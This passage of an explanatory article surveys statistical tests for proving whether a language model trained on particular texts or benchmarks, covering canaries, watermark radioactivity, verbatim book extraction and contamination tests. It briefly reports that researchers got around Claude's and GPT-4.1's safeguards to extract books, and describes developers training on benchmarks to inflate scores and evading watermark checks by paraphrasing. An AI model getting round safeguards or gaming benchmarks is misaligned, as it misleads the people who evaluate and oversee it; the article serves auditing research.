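A finished article usually differs from its drafts in quality and structure, so a model may give it a lower loss than the drafts without having trained on it. Publication also changes what other people write, and the model may train on that writing. Zhang and colleagues consider this second problem more serious because it remains even if the author chose the published version at random.

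Suppose J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name from a list at random, and "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of the books and trains only on freely licensed pages such as Wikipedia. The model will probably still give the first book a lower loss with the name "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. A test that compares these losses would then wrongly indicate that the developer trained on the book. To calculate the test's true false-positive rate, someone would have to imagine the book published under each alternative name, rewrite everything on the web that it influenced, and retrain the model.

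The random choice of name justifies concluding only that something in the training data depended on the published book. But plaintiffs in copyright cases usually claim that the book itself was in the data. Some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence. A model could also learn to do that from reviews and Wikipedia pages about the books.

### Testing a whole collection

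Maini and colleagues call their approach dataset inference because it tests whether a developer trained on a whole collection instead of a single text. In their scenario, a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, gets access to the model's log-probabilities and runs the test on a writer's behalf. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, propose a version that needs only text replies, though it can miss training on less than half of the collection.

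Pooling many texts helps because it averages out the random variation between them, but it does not remove a systematic difference between the suspected texts and the comparison texts. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) compared sets of 13 arXiv papers with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The model they tested had trained on neither, yet the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would only have made the wrong answer more certain. Dataset inference therefore needs both collections to come from the same distribution, and the critics doubt that an outsider can arrange this.

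### What conformal tests guarantee

Two more recent methods make this condition explicit and come with proofs of what follows from it. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal p-values, which have the same form as the permutation p-value in the first section, with the suspected item in place of the published order and known non-members in place of the shuffles.

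This p-value is provably valid for any amount of data, as long as the suspected item would be exchangeable with the known non-members if it were a non-member. The auditor does not have to retrain the target model. With 99 known non-members, the p-value cannot be below 0.01.

An auditor with many suspected items can also limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are false (counted as zero if a run makes no accusations). This addresses the problem in the first section's example of 1,000 authors, where most accusations were false.

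The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor ranks the p-values of *m* items from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *a* × k/m, where *a* is the target rate, and flags the first *k* items. For example, with 100 suspected texts and a target of 10%, the auditor can flag 20 texts if the twentieth p-value is at most 0.02.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, apply this procedure to language models. They first estimate what share of the suspected texts are non-members and multiply every p-value by that share, which increases power. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of many suspected texts. In one test on WikiMIA with a target of 5%, the measured rate of false identifications was 4.9%, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method.

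That result does not answer the objection about dates. All the non-members in WikiMIA are from after 2023, so those used to set the p-values are as recent as those used to count the errors. In a real dispute, the suspected texts would be old, so a false positive would be an old text that the model had not trained on, and WikiMIA contains no such texts. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining known non-members from material written after the cutoff or from private documents, the same sources that Zhang and colleagues criticise.

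The method also found only about 2% to 6% of the members on GPT-NeoX-20B, depending on the score, when the target allowed up to 10% of the identifications to be false. With one of the scores, it found 86% when the target allowed up to half to be false.

Even when the exchangeability condition holds, the guarantee covers only the average false-positive rate over texts. The rate for a particular text can be far higher, as in the toy case. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found a systematic version of this problem in image classifiers, where attacks often flagged unseen images that closely resembled a training image. On such images, the false-positive rate was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset.

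Rezaei and Liu imagine a trial in which an auditor presents a list of images that a model allegedly trained on and reports that the test has a low overall false-positive rate. The defendant responds with new images that resemble those on the list, and the test flags many of them too. The auditor may have found a kind of image that the model trained on, but cannot show which images of that kind were in the training data. Rezaei and Liu compare this with DNA evidence, where analysts calculate the chance of a random match for the relevant population group.

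### How strong the signal is now

Even a perfectly matched comparison helps only if training on a text leaves a detectable trace. In October 2026, two groups measured that trace in OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published.

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test set from nine kinds of training data, including web pages, code and scientific papers. It draws non-members from the same sources as the members, discards any that overlap heavily with the training data, and then selects members that match the non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in quality and date. A classifier that saw only the words of each text, and never queried a model, had an average AUC of 0.50, no better than chance.

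The best AUC among 18 attacks was 0.68. Two attacks reached it, including one of the oldest and simplest, which compares the model's loss on a text with the text's size after ordinary file compression. The 15 attacks that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58.

Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect, with the more effective attacks averaging an AUC of 0.86 on them and 0.59 on everything else. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching, AUCs rose in some cases and fell in others, by as much as 0.42, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct an unmatched result.

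Banaei and colleagues built a comparison that outsiders lack, between a model trained on certain documents and one trained without them. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using the official data in the official order except for 0.2% of the data slots, which they filled with their own documents. These came from 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document of each pair was inserted. The official model, trained without the inserted documents, provided baseline scores for them.

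The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, with one document in each pair inserted only once. Relative to the official model, the inserted document's log-probability rose by an average of 0.0221 per token more than its partner's. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, that difference multiplies the total probability by about four billion. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

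This was still too little to identify individual documents, because the scores of non-members also moved, by very different amounts. With the official model as the reference, the AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught only 3.8% of members. If 0.2% of the suspected documents were members, more than 99% of those it flagged would be non-members. Without any reference model, the best AUC was 0.566.

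With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of StackExchange posts at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. Detection rose with repetition, to about 41% for arXiv papers that appeared four times in the training data and 79% for those that appeared eight times, though each estimate comes from only about 100 pairs.

The Harry Potter problem also appeared in the experiment, where it could be measured. ArXiv papers that the model never trained on gained 0.0421 per token, apparently because it had trained on other arXiv papers. That is almost twice the extra 0.0232 gained by papers it did train on. An auditor who compared the two models on a paper, without a matched non-member, could easily mistake this general gain for evidence of training on that paper.

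Collections gave much stronger evidence. With the official model as the reference, the test needed 13 matched pairs to reach 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate. It needed 14 with a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public version of the model from before this stage of training. These numbers come from one small model and should not be taken as requirements for audits of larger ones.

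The coin flips can also make the false-positive rate exact. If the model does not depend on them, each pair is equally likely to favour either document, so the auditor can calculate a p-value by randomly swapping the labels within pairs. A poor reference model would reduce the test's power without adding false positives. A publisher could run this test on a commercial model by flipping the coins before releasing anything, keeping the other half of the documents private and getting log-probability access. Even then, a positive result could come from other people's quotations of the published half.

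## Which claims about training data can be proved?

Before publishing a text, an author can add a randomly chosen marker to it and record it. A later test of whether a model was trained on the text then has a known false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues recommend using random canaries or watermarks for this. For texts already published, they recommend looking for long passages that a model reproduces word for word.

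### Random canaries

Suppose a publisher makes a list of N random strings, draws one with equal probability and hides it in the code of its web pages, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. An auditor later scores all N strings by the probability that a model assigns them. The canary's rank is the number of strings on the list, including the canary itself, that score at least as high as it does. If the model is independent of the draw, then

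Pr[rank ≤ k] ≤ k/N.

This is true because, for any fixed model, the N strings have fixed scores, and at most k of them can have rank k or better (ties can only reduce that number). Since the draw is independent of the model, it lands on one of those strings with probability at most k/N. This limit is the same for every model that training could have produced, so it also holds on average over the randomness of training.

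With N = 1,000, an auditor who wants a false-positive rate of at most 1% makes an accusation if the canary ranks in the top ten. A canary in fourth place has a p-value of 0.004. A single canary from this list cannot give a p-value below 0.001, but several canaries can give much stronger evidence. If the publisher draws two canaries from separate lists, the chance that both rank first under the null hypothesis is one in a million. The chance that twenty canaries all rank in the top half of their lists is about the same, although none of those results would be convincing alone.

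If the list is too long to score in full, the auditor can compare the canary with 999 alternatives drawn at random from the list and calculate a permutation p-value.

If the API returns only text, the auditor can prompt the model with an article up to the canary's position and ask for the next characters. If the model is independent of the draw, the probability that *g* different guesses include the right string is at most *g*/*N*. This version has less power, because the model must have memorised the string well enough to write it out.

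The bound fails if some strings were more likely to be drawn than others. People who choose "random" numbers by hand tend to pick certain ones, and a model may rank those same numbers highly. Suppose a publisher had a 5% chance of picking 777 from 1,000 numbers, and the model ranks 777 first because of other training data. A rule that accuses only when the canary ranks first then has a false-positive rate of 5%, not 0.1%. In general, the bound becomes k times the probability of the most likely string.

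The bound also doesn't hold if the publisher chooses the list after seeing the model, because almost any string would rank first against 999 others picked for their low probability under the model. The publisher's dated record must therefore cover both the list and the draw.

Copying causes a different problem. If another site mirrors the publisher's pages, including the code, a developer may train on the mirror without ever visiting the original. The model then depends on the draw, so rejecting independence is correct. The rejection supports the claim that the developer trained on some copy of the page, but not that it took the page from the publisher. This is a milder form of the Harry Potter problem, since people are much less likely to repeat a hidden, meaningless string than a famous character's name.

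### Training on watermarked text

A watermark spreads the random draw through the whole text, and its secret key serves as the canary. AI developers whose models already watermark their replies need no separate canary. A model trained on text with a green-list watermark picks up some of the same preference for green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls such text radioactive and describes how the key holder can test another model for this preference.

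The null hypothesis is that the suspect model was not trained on text with this watermark. If so, the number of green tokens, counted once per distinct combination of preceding tokens and next token, follows the same binomial distribution as in unmarked text. Training on watermarked text may bias the model only slightly toward green tokens, so the test needs a lot of text. With γ = 1/4, a model that chose green tokens 25.5% of the time over 225,000 tokens would give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

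Most of the suspect model's output is uninformative. The green lists for different sequences of preceding tokens are unrelated, so the model can have learned the watermark's preferences only for sequences that occurred in its training data. The auditor therefore tries to recreate those sequences, and the method depends on the available access:

- If the auditor can see which next token the model prefers at every position of a supplied text, the auditor feeds in watermarked text and checks how many of the preferred tokens are green. This requires the weights or an unusually detailed log-probability interface.
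- If the auditor gets only text replies, the auditor sends prompts like those behind the watermarked text. Only tokens that follow a sequence found in watermarked text count towards the score.

To test this, Sander and colleagues had a Llama model write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They then fine-tuned (further trained) an older Llama model on datasets of that size with different shares of watermarked text. The p-values also depended on whether the auditor had the training texts, as a developer might if it had logged its replies to a customer it suspected.

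| Access to the suspect model | Auditor has the watermarked training texts | Auditor has only other text with the same watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred next token at every position | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% watermarked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% watermarked |
| Text replies only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% watermarked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 10% watermarked |

These are typical values, since the paper mostly averages log p-values over several runs. The text-only test used about 1.5 million tokens of replies from roughly 10,000 queries.

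Prompting the suspect model with watermarked text creates a new source of false positives. Suppose the prompt contains "The weather is nice. The weather is", and "nice" is green after "weather is". Almost any language model will continue with "nice", whatever its training data, because it copies from the prompt. The auditor must therefore skip every sequence of preceding tokens that already appeared in the prompt. Ordinary watermark detection scores each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once, but that would still count the copied "nice".

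Without this extra rule, the text-only test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had never trained on watermarked text. Adding the rule raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected under the null hypothesis. The checks covered a few dozen runs at most, so they cannot confirm that a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ is accurate. For values that small, the test relies on the assumption that the hash function makes the green lists independent of each other.

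A watermark that is easy to detect in text may still be hard to detect in a model trained on that text. In another experiment, every training text carried a watermark and the auditor saw only the model's replies. The typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the green list depended on one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ when it depended on two and 0.04 when it depended on four. In the training texts, the watermark was almost equally easy to detect in all three cases. With four tokens, however, each sequence recurs less often in training, and the auditor's text contains fewer of the sequences the model saw.

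### Detecting distillation

More recent experiments cover distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write four sets of solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. One set was watermarked with TextSeal (the two-key variant of the Gumbel-type watermark), one with the ordinary Gumbel-type watermark and one with SynthID-Text, and the fourth had no watermark. They discarded wrong, incomplete or repetitive solutions, which left about 2,000 to 2,400 per set, and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set.

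Training raised the student's score on a standard set of school mathematics problems from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, whether or not the training solutions were watermarked. To look for the trace, the researchers fed the training solutions back into each student and scored its preferred next tokens, using only distinct combinations that the student could not have copied from earlier in the same solution. This left 1.4 to 2.2 million scored tokens per version. The p-values were about 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal, 10⁻²⁵ for the ordinary Gumbel-type watermark and 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID-Text. TextSeal had the lowest p-value partly because it had more usable solutions. When the researchers gave every student the same amount of data, the ordinary Gumbel-type watermark left the strongest trace.

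This is good evidence that watermarks can survive distillation, but the exact numbers are less trustworthy. The paper gives no p-value for the student trained on unwatermarked solutions, which would have been the most direct check for false positives. Its comparison of scoring formulas lists a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal, without explaining why this differs from 10⁻³⁶. TextSeal's p-values also rely on an approximation to the null distribution, which Sander and colleagues checked on a million Wikipedia passages. That is enough to verify false-positive rates of around one in 10,000, but not one in 10³⁶.

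In the experiment, the auditor also had full access to the student and the exact solutions it trained on. A developer who suspects a competitor of training on its model's replies may have logs of those replies, but will usually get only text from the competitor's model.

Even a valid rejection shows only that the student depends on the key. The student's developer may never have queried the teacher, because other users also post watermarked text on the web, where any crawler can collect it. A trace becomes weaker evidence of deliberate distillation as more of the watermarked model's text reaches the web.

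A negative result does not prove that a model wasn't trained on watermarked text, either. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) studied federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send only the resulting model changes to a central server. In the simulation, 2 of the 30 participants used watermarked text. When the server averaged all the changes, one green-list watermark gave a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. When the server discarded unusual changes, the p-value rose to 0.28. This filtering raised the model's prediction error by at most 0.34% across the settings tested. A different watermark, based on a fixed random sequence, left no detectable trace even without filtering.

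### Passages that a model reproduces

It is too late to plant a canary or a watermark in an existing book, but its author can try to extract the text by getting the model to write out a long passage from only a short prompt. This evidence can matter in court. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two US copyright judgments on model training issued by early 2026 both noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works.

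Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue without supplying any more of the text. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. Most experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

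A hundred words is about 130 tokens. If a model that had not been trained on the passage gave each correct token a typical probability of one in four, it would produce the whole passage with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁸. The prompt should be short because a longer one could contain the passage or make it easy to guess.

Zhang and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a bound using a "universe of plausible outputs", U, which contains every continuation that could reasonably follow the prompts. If the auditor tries |P| prompts and all the outputs in U are about equally likely beforehand, the false-positive rate is at most roughly |P|/|U|. With a thousand prompts and a trillion plausible outputs, that is one in a billion. U is tiny for a prompt like "1 2 3 4", which has hardly any plausible continuation except "5 6 7 8", so that output proves nothing. The first half of a sentence in a news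 article has too many possible continuations to count.

However, nobody drew the passage from U the way the canary was drawn from its list, and Zhang and colleagues do not define exactly what U contains. The assumption that all continuations are equally likely is also false, since some are much more natural than others. A more accurate bound would multiply the number of prompts by the highest probability that a model not trained on the passage would give it. An outsider can't measure that probability, for the same reason that ordinary membership inference fails.

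Extraction is therefore not certification in the strict sense, but it is often convincing because the estimated probability can be wrong by an enormous factor without changing the conclusion. A probability a trillion trillion times larger than 10⁻⁷⁸ would still be only 10⁻⁵⁴. Zhang and colleagues add that existing extraction studies report no evidence of false positives.

An auditor has to compare a model's continuation with the original text, because even a fluent, confident continuation may not be training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) prompted a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the first half of each of 1,000 passages from its training data, generated several 50-token continuations per passage, and kept the one that scored highest on a membership test. Even with the best methods, nearly half of the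 selected continuations were wrong. A second filter, set to let through 5% of the wrong continuations, kept only about 41% of the right ones.

### From the output to its source

A long match shows that the model learned the passage from somewhere, but the developer may not have had the document in question. To test this, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the model could complete exactly from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

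The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted sequences. When the researchers deleted all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, that figure fell to about 1%. They searched the training data for a random sample of the sequences the models could still complete and found near-duplicates of all of them, which had escaped the filter because of small differences. Under the strictest filter, the sequences the models could still complete were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had independently composed the missing text.

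This result concerns much shorter sequences than those in the book experiments, and many such sequences appear in many different documents. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the sequences a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could complete included many software licences and other boilerplate. If a model reproduces a licence exactly, that does not show which of the thousands of programs containing the licence were in the training data.

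A model can reproduce a long text exactly even if it never trained on an intact copy. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts of about 1,000 characters that were almost certainly too recent for the models to have seen. They made 2,000 corrupted copies of each, for example by replacing half the tokens with random ones, and fine-tuned models on these copies. Even a model with half a billion parameters then reproduced one of the texts exactly. Its developer could truthfully say that the dataset contained no intact copy of the text, although the model had obviously learned the text from that dataset. The definition of training on a work therefore needs to include training on altered copies.

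Quotations also weaken the inference. A famous paragraph may appear in reviews, school essays and collections of quotations, so a model can reproduce it even if its developer never had the book. Scattered quotations might account for a single page, but they are not a plausible source for 95.8% of a novel. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is harder to attribute to the book itself, because the model stopped at the end of the first chapter, which publishers often post as a free sample. It stopped because it refused to continue, so the low figure is also poor evidence that it had memorised no more.

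Extracting nearly all of a book from a model still doesn't show which copy the developer used. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the books they tested are available in several common training datasets and pirate libraries. The developer may have used any of these or bought the book. To prove which edition or website the text came from, an author would have to find a difference between the copies, such as a misprint, and ideally one that the publisher had placed at random.

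### Auditing how much training reveals

Canaries can also show how much a training method reveals about individual records. Differential privacy limits this. In the simplest form of differential privacy, a training method satisfies the definition with parameter ε if adding or removing any single record changes the probability of every possible outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0, the trained model reveals nothing about whether a record was included. Developers who claim a small ε rely on a mathematical proof about their algorithm, and a programming error can make the claim false.

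An auditor can test the claim by flipping a fair coin for each of many canaries and including in the training data only those that come up heads. After training, the auditor examines the model and guesses the flips. The odds of heads are even before the auditor sees the model, and if the claim is true, seeing it changes them by a factor of at most e^ε. Each guess is then right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), whatever method the auditor uses. The same limit applies given the outcomes of the earlier guesses, so the chance of getting at least k guesses right is no greater than it would be if each guess were independently right with this probability.

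If ε = 1, each guess has at most a 73.1% chance of being right. An auditor who gets all of 100 guesses right can reject the claim with a p-value of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The same test rejects every value of ε below about 3.49 at the 5% level, so the auditor can certify that ε is at least 3.49. If 90 of the 100 guesses are right, the certified lower bound is about 1.6.

Zhang and colleagues cite *Privacy auditing with one (1) training run* by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) as one example of such an audit. It needs only one run because it randomises many canaries at once, whereas earlier audits compared many models trained with and without a canary. An outsider could run such an audit through a service that fine-tunes models on customers' data, but usually cannot insert canaries into the original training data of a commercial model.

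The canaries do not have to resemble real records. Differential privacy must hold for every possible record, so a leak of artificial strings is enough to refute the claimed limit. But a high lower bound measured with canaries does not show that ordinary records leak as much.

Wrong guesses can't certify that a model leaks nothing. An auditor who gets 50 of 100 guesses right has no evidence of leakage, but a better method of guessing might have got them all right. The model may reveal the canaries only in response to a prompt that nobody tried, or hold them in encrypted form, like the hidden dataset that Oren and colleagues describe. Even if the auditor guesses correctly for all 100 canaries, the audit can't certify a value of ε above 3.49 at the 5% level, however much the model has memorised.

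## Can a model be shown to have trained on a public benchmark, or cleared of it?

Many benchmarks for comparing models are public files, so their questions can get into a model's training data by accident or because a developer wants a higher score. Researchers call this contamination. In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over a set of ten-option questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 16.1% to 47.5%.

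Certifying that a model trained on a benchmark requires a different test from certifying that it did not, because the two claims have opposite null hypotheses. The first claim is much easier to certify.

### Comparing the published order with shuffles

Developers train language models on long stretches of text, so a model trained on a benchmark file learns something about the order of the questions. Oren and colleagues use a permutation test to detect this, comparing the model's score for the published order with its scores for *M* random shuffles. As in the first section's example, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + M), where *b* is the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order. This p-value is valid only if the questions were equally likely to appear in any order.

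The paper mistakenly describes the p-value as the proportion of shuffles with a lower likelihood than the published order, which would give a heavily contaminated model a p-value near 1. The formula beside it correctly counts the shuffles with a higher likelihood but omits ties.

A model may also assign some orders a higher probability for reasons other than having trained on the benchmark. For example, it may give a high probability to any order that puts two near-identical questions side by side. This doesn't invalidate the test, because it affects the published order and the shuffles alike. But it reduces the test's power, since a few shuffles may by chance get a higher probability than the published order even if the model trained on it.

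Oren and colleagues' faster method, the sharded test, is less sensitive to lucky shuffles. For each of the file's *r* pieces, or shards, it calculates

sᵢ = (log-probability of the published order) − (average log-probability of the shuffled orders).

Under the null hypothesis these differences average zero. The auditor tests this with the statistic t = s̄/(s/√r), where s̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the differences across r shards. If 50 shards have a mean difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, t is 2.83 and the p-value is about 0.003.

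This p-value is approximate. Its error has been proven to vanish as the number of shards grows if the questions are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. In Oren and colleagues' experiments, the test detected the most contamination with only 10 to 20 shards, and the approximation has the least theoretical support when shards are few.

### How many copies the test can detect

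Oren and colleagues measured the power of both versions by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They mixed in ten test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 questions each, repeating some more often than others.

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-values from the sharded test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA | 0.16, 0.48, 0.46 |
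| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹, 3 × 10⁻¹³, about 10⁻³⁸ or less |
| 50 | PIQA and two parts of MMLU | about 10⁻³⁸ or less |
| 100 | one part of MMLU | about 10⁻³⁸ or less |

The permutation test gave the same verdicts. With ten or more copies, its p-value was about 0.01, the lowest that 100 shuffles allow.

In a further experiment with one, two, four and seven copies, the test began to detect some test sets at two copies. The researchers put the threshold for reliable detection at around four copies. They cite earlier work in which a single copy barely changed benchmark scores, so the contamination that the test misses may also be the least harmful. Larger models memorise more, so both the detection threshold and the effect of a single copy may differ for them.

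Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, points out that the test detects a dataset only as a file, so it misses questions that entered the training data as paraphrases, in another format or one at a time. It would also miss a dataset whose questions the developer shuffled before training.

### Files that nobody shuffled

Oren and colleagues then tested four open models on eight public benchmarks, with BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, as a control. Most p-values were unremarkable. The lowest was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

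They don't present this as proof that Mistral's developer trained on ARC-Easy. They report 38 p-values, and multiplying the p-value of 0.001 by 38 to correct for this gives 0.038, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. They also made choices while developing the test that no simple correction accounts for.

They also could not be sure that ARC-Easy was in random order. BioMedLM gave a p-value of 0.80 on the same file, which makes an obvious problem with the order unlikely, but Mistral-7B might pick up patterns in the order that BioMedLM misses.

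MMLU consists of 57 separate files on subjects from law to psychology. On 14 of them, the test wrongly flagged BioMedLM or GPT-2. BioMedLM's training data did not include MMLU, and the GPT-2 models are older than the benchmark. The researchers suspect that the questions in these files are not in random order.

They dropped the 14 files and combined the p-values for the other 43, which gave 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral. These p-values don't guarantee a false-positive rate, because the control models can reveal that a file is not in random order but cannot show that the remaining files are.

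Benchmark authors could solve this problem by randomly shuffling the questions before release and announcing the shuffle, as Oren and colleagues recommend. The published order would then work like a canary drawn at random from all possible orders.

### Getting the log-probabilities

The test also requires the log-probability of a text that the auditor supplies. OpenAI's *Create completion* documents an interface that can repeat a prompt and return log-probabilities, but it names only three old models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three. By November, OpenAI no longer listed them as awaiting shutdown, so they are presumably no longer available.

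The chat interface described in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) returns log-probabilities only for the tokens the model generates and a few likely alternatives at each position, so an auditor cannot use it to compute the log-probability of a benchmark file in a chosen order.

The test is therefore practical mainly for models with downloadable weights. Software that serves such models can return log-probabilities for every token of a prompt, as the example code in FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs* does. For a closed model, the auditor may need special access from the developer.

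### Watermarked questions

Benchmark developers can make a stronger test possible by watermarking the questions before release. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) used a Llama model to rewrite the questions of three existing benchmarks with a green-list watermark, with a different secret key for each benchmark. For example, an unfinished sentence about acceleration became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" In the rewritten question, 73% of the tokens were green, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

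Three Llama models scored about as well on the rewritten ARC-Easy as on the original, and their ranking stayed the same. In other benchmarks, the rewriting made some questions lose their meaning, especially mathematical questions, which allow less choice of words.

To test a model, the auditor feeds it the watermarked questions and counts how many of its most likely next tokens are green, as in the earlier tests for radioactive text. If the model never trained on the watermarked questions, about half should be green.

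Predicting the questions well does not alone make a clean model fail this test. The model predicts each token from the preceding text, which contains no information about the next green list unless the same pair of preceding tokens has already occurred.

Sander and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens and inserted the three benchmarks 0, 4, 8 or 16 times. The table gives the p-value and the rise in accuracy in percentage points.

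| Times inserted | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (+5.1) |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (+9.5) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The test detected every gain of more than about four points. It was weakest on ARC-Challenge, which has only 64,000 tokens, compared with 325,000 for the MMLU questions. The test can detect a small bias if it scores many tokens. After 16 insertions of ARC-Easy, only 53% of the model's preferred tokens were green, but across 47,000 scored tokens that gives a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹.

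The paper mistakenly calls the p-value an upper bound on the probability that the model did not train on the benchmark. That probability also depends on how common contamination is.

Like the order test, this test needs more than ordinary text replies. Outsiders can run it on open models, but the developer of a closed model would have to run it or provide access. Sander and colleagues designed it for accidental contamination. A developer who wanted to cheat could evade it by paraphrasing the questions before training, or by training the model only on the answers.

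### Planted answers

*DyePack* needs only the model's answers, so an auditor can use it with any API. Before releasing a benchmark, the benchmark's developers add extra questions containing unusual phrases such as "Trust your intuition". For each phrase, they randomly pick one answer option and mark it as correct in every question with that phrase, whatever the true answer is. A model that trains on the benchmark may learn to choose the marked option whenever it encounters the phrase. A model that did not train on it cannot predict the random picks, so its expected score on the extra questions is no better than chance.

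The auditor later asks the extra questions and notes the model's most frequent answer for each phrase. If there are *B* phrases and *K* options, and the model is independent of the draws, the number of phrases for which this answer matches the marked option follows a binomial distribution with *B* trials and probability 1/K. With eight phrases and ten options, the probability of seven or more matches is

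8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷.

The auditor must count phrases instead of questions. Suppose the same single phrase appears in 100 questions, and a clean model answers "A" whenever it is unsure. If the answer drawn for that phrase is "A", which has a probability of one in ten, the model would match all 100 marked answers. The 100 questions share a single draw, so they provide only one piece of evidence.

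Cheng and colleagues trained five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for one pass over a file in which a tenth of the questions carried planted answers. Before this training, no model matched more than one of the eight phrases. Afterward, every model matched at least seven on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, and all eight on another multiple-choice benchmark.

The paper also adapts the method to open-ended questions by planting opening sentences such as "Ah, an interesting one!" Four models again matched all eight phrases, while Llama 2 matched only four of them. The binomial formula gives a probability of 0.5% for Llama 2's result, but the paper prints 5.02%.

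The false-positive rate is exact, but detection is not guaranteed. Anyone who reads the released file may notice the phrases and delete the questions that contain them. In the main experiments, the models trained only on the test file, whereas a real developer would mix it with a vast amount of other text. The method also does not work for benchmarks that are already public.

Mistakes in an existing answer key allow a weaker version of the same check. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) applies it to tests in which a model chooses a word's meaning in context. If high scores came from memorised public answers, models would repeat the mistakes, and their accuracy on those items would fall once reviewers corrected the key. The paper found that the models' answers agreed with the lexicographers instead, and attributes this to competence. But nobody drew the mistakes at random,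 so the check has no known false-positive rate. It also can't rule out that a model trained on the questions without their answers.

### How much contamination an audit could miss

An audit may find nothing because the model is clean or because the test has little power. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used the sharded test with a 5% threshold, along with two other methods, to select uncontaminated pairs of models and benchmarks for an experiment. In Oren and colleagues' experiment, the sharded test would have missed all three test sets that appeared once in the training data at that threshold.

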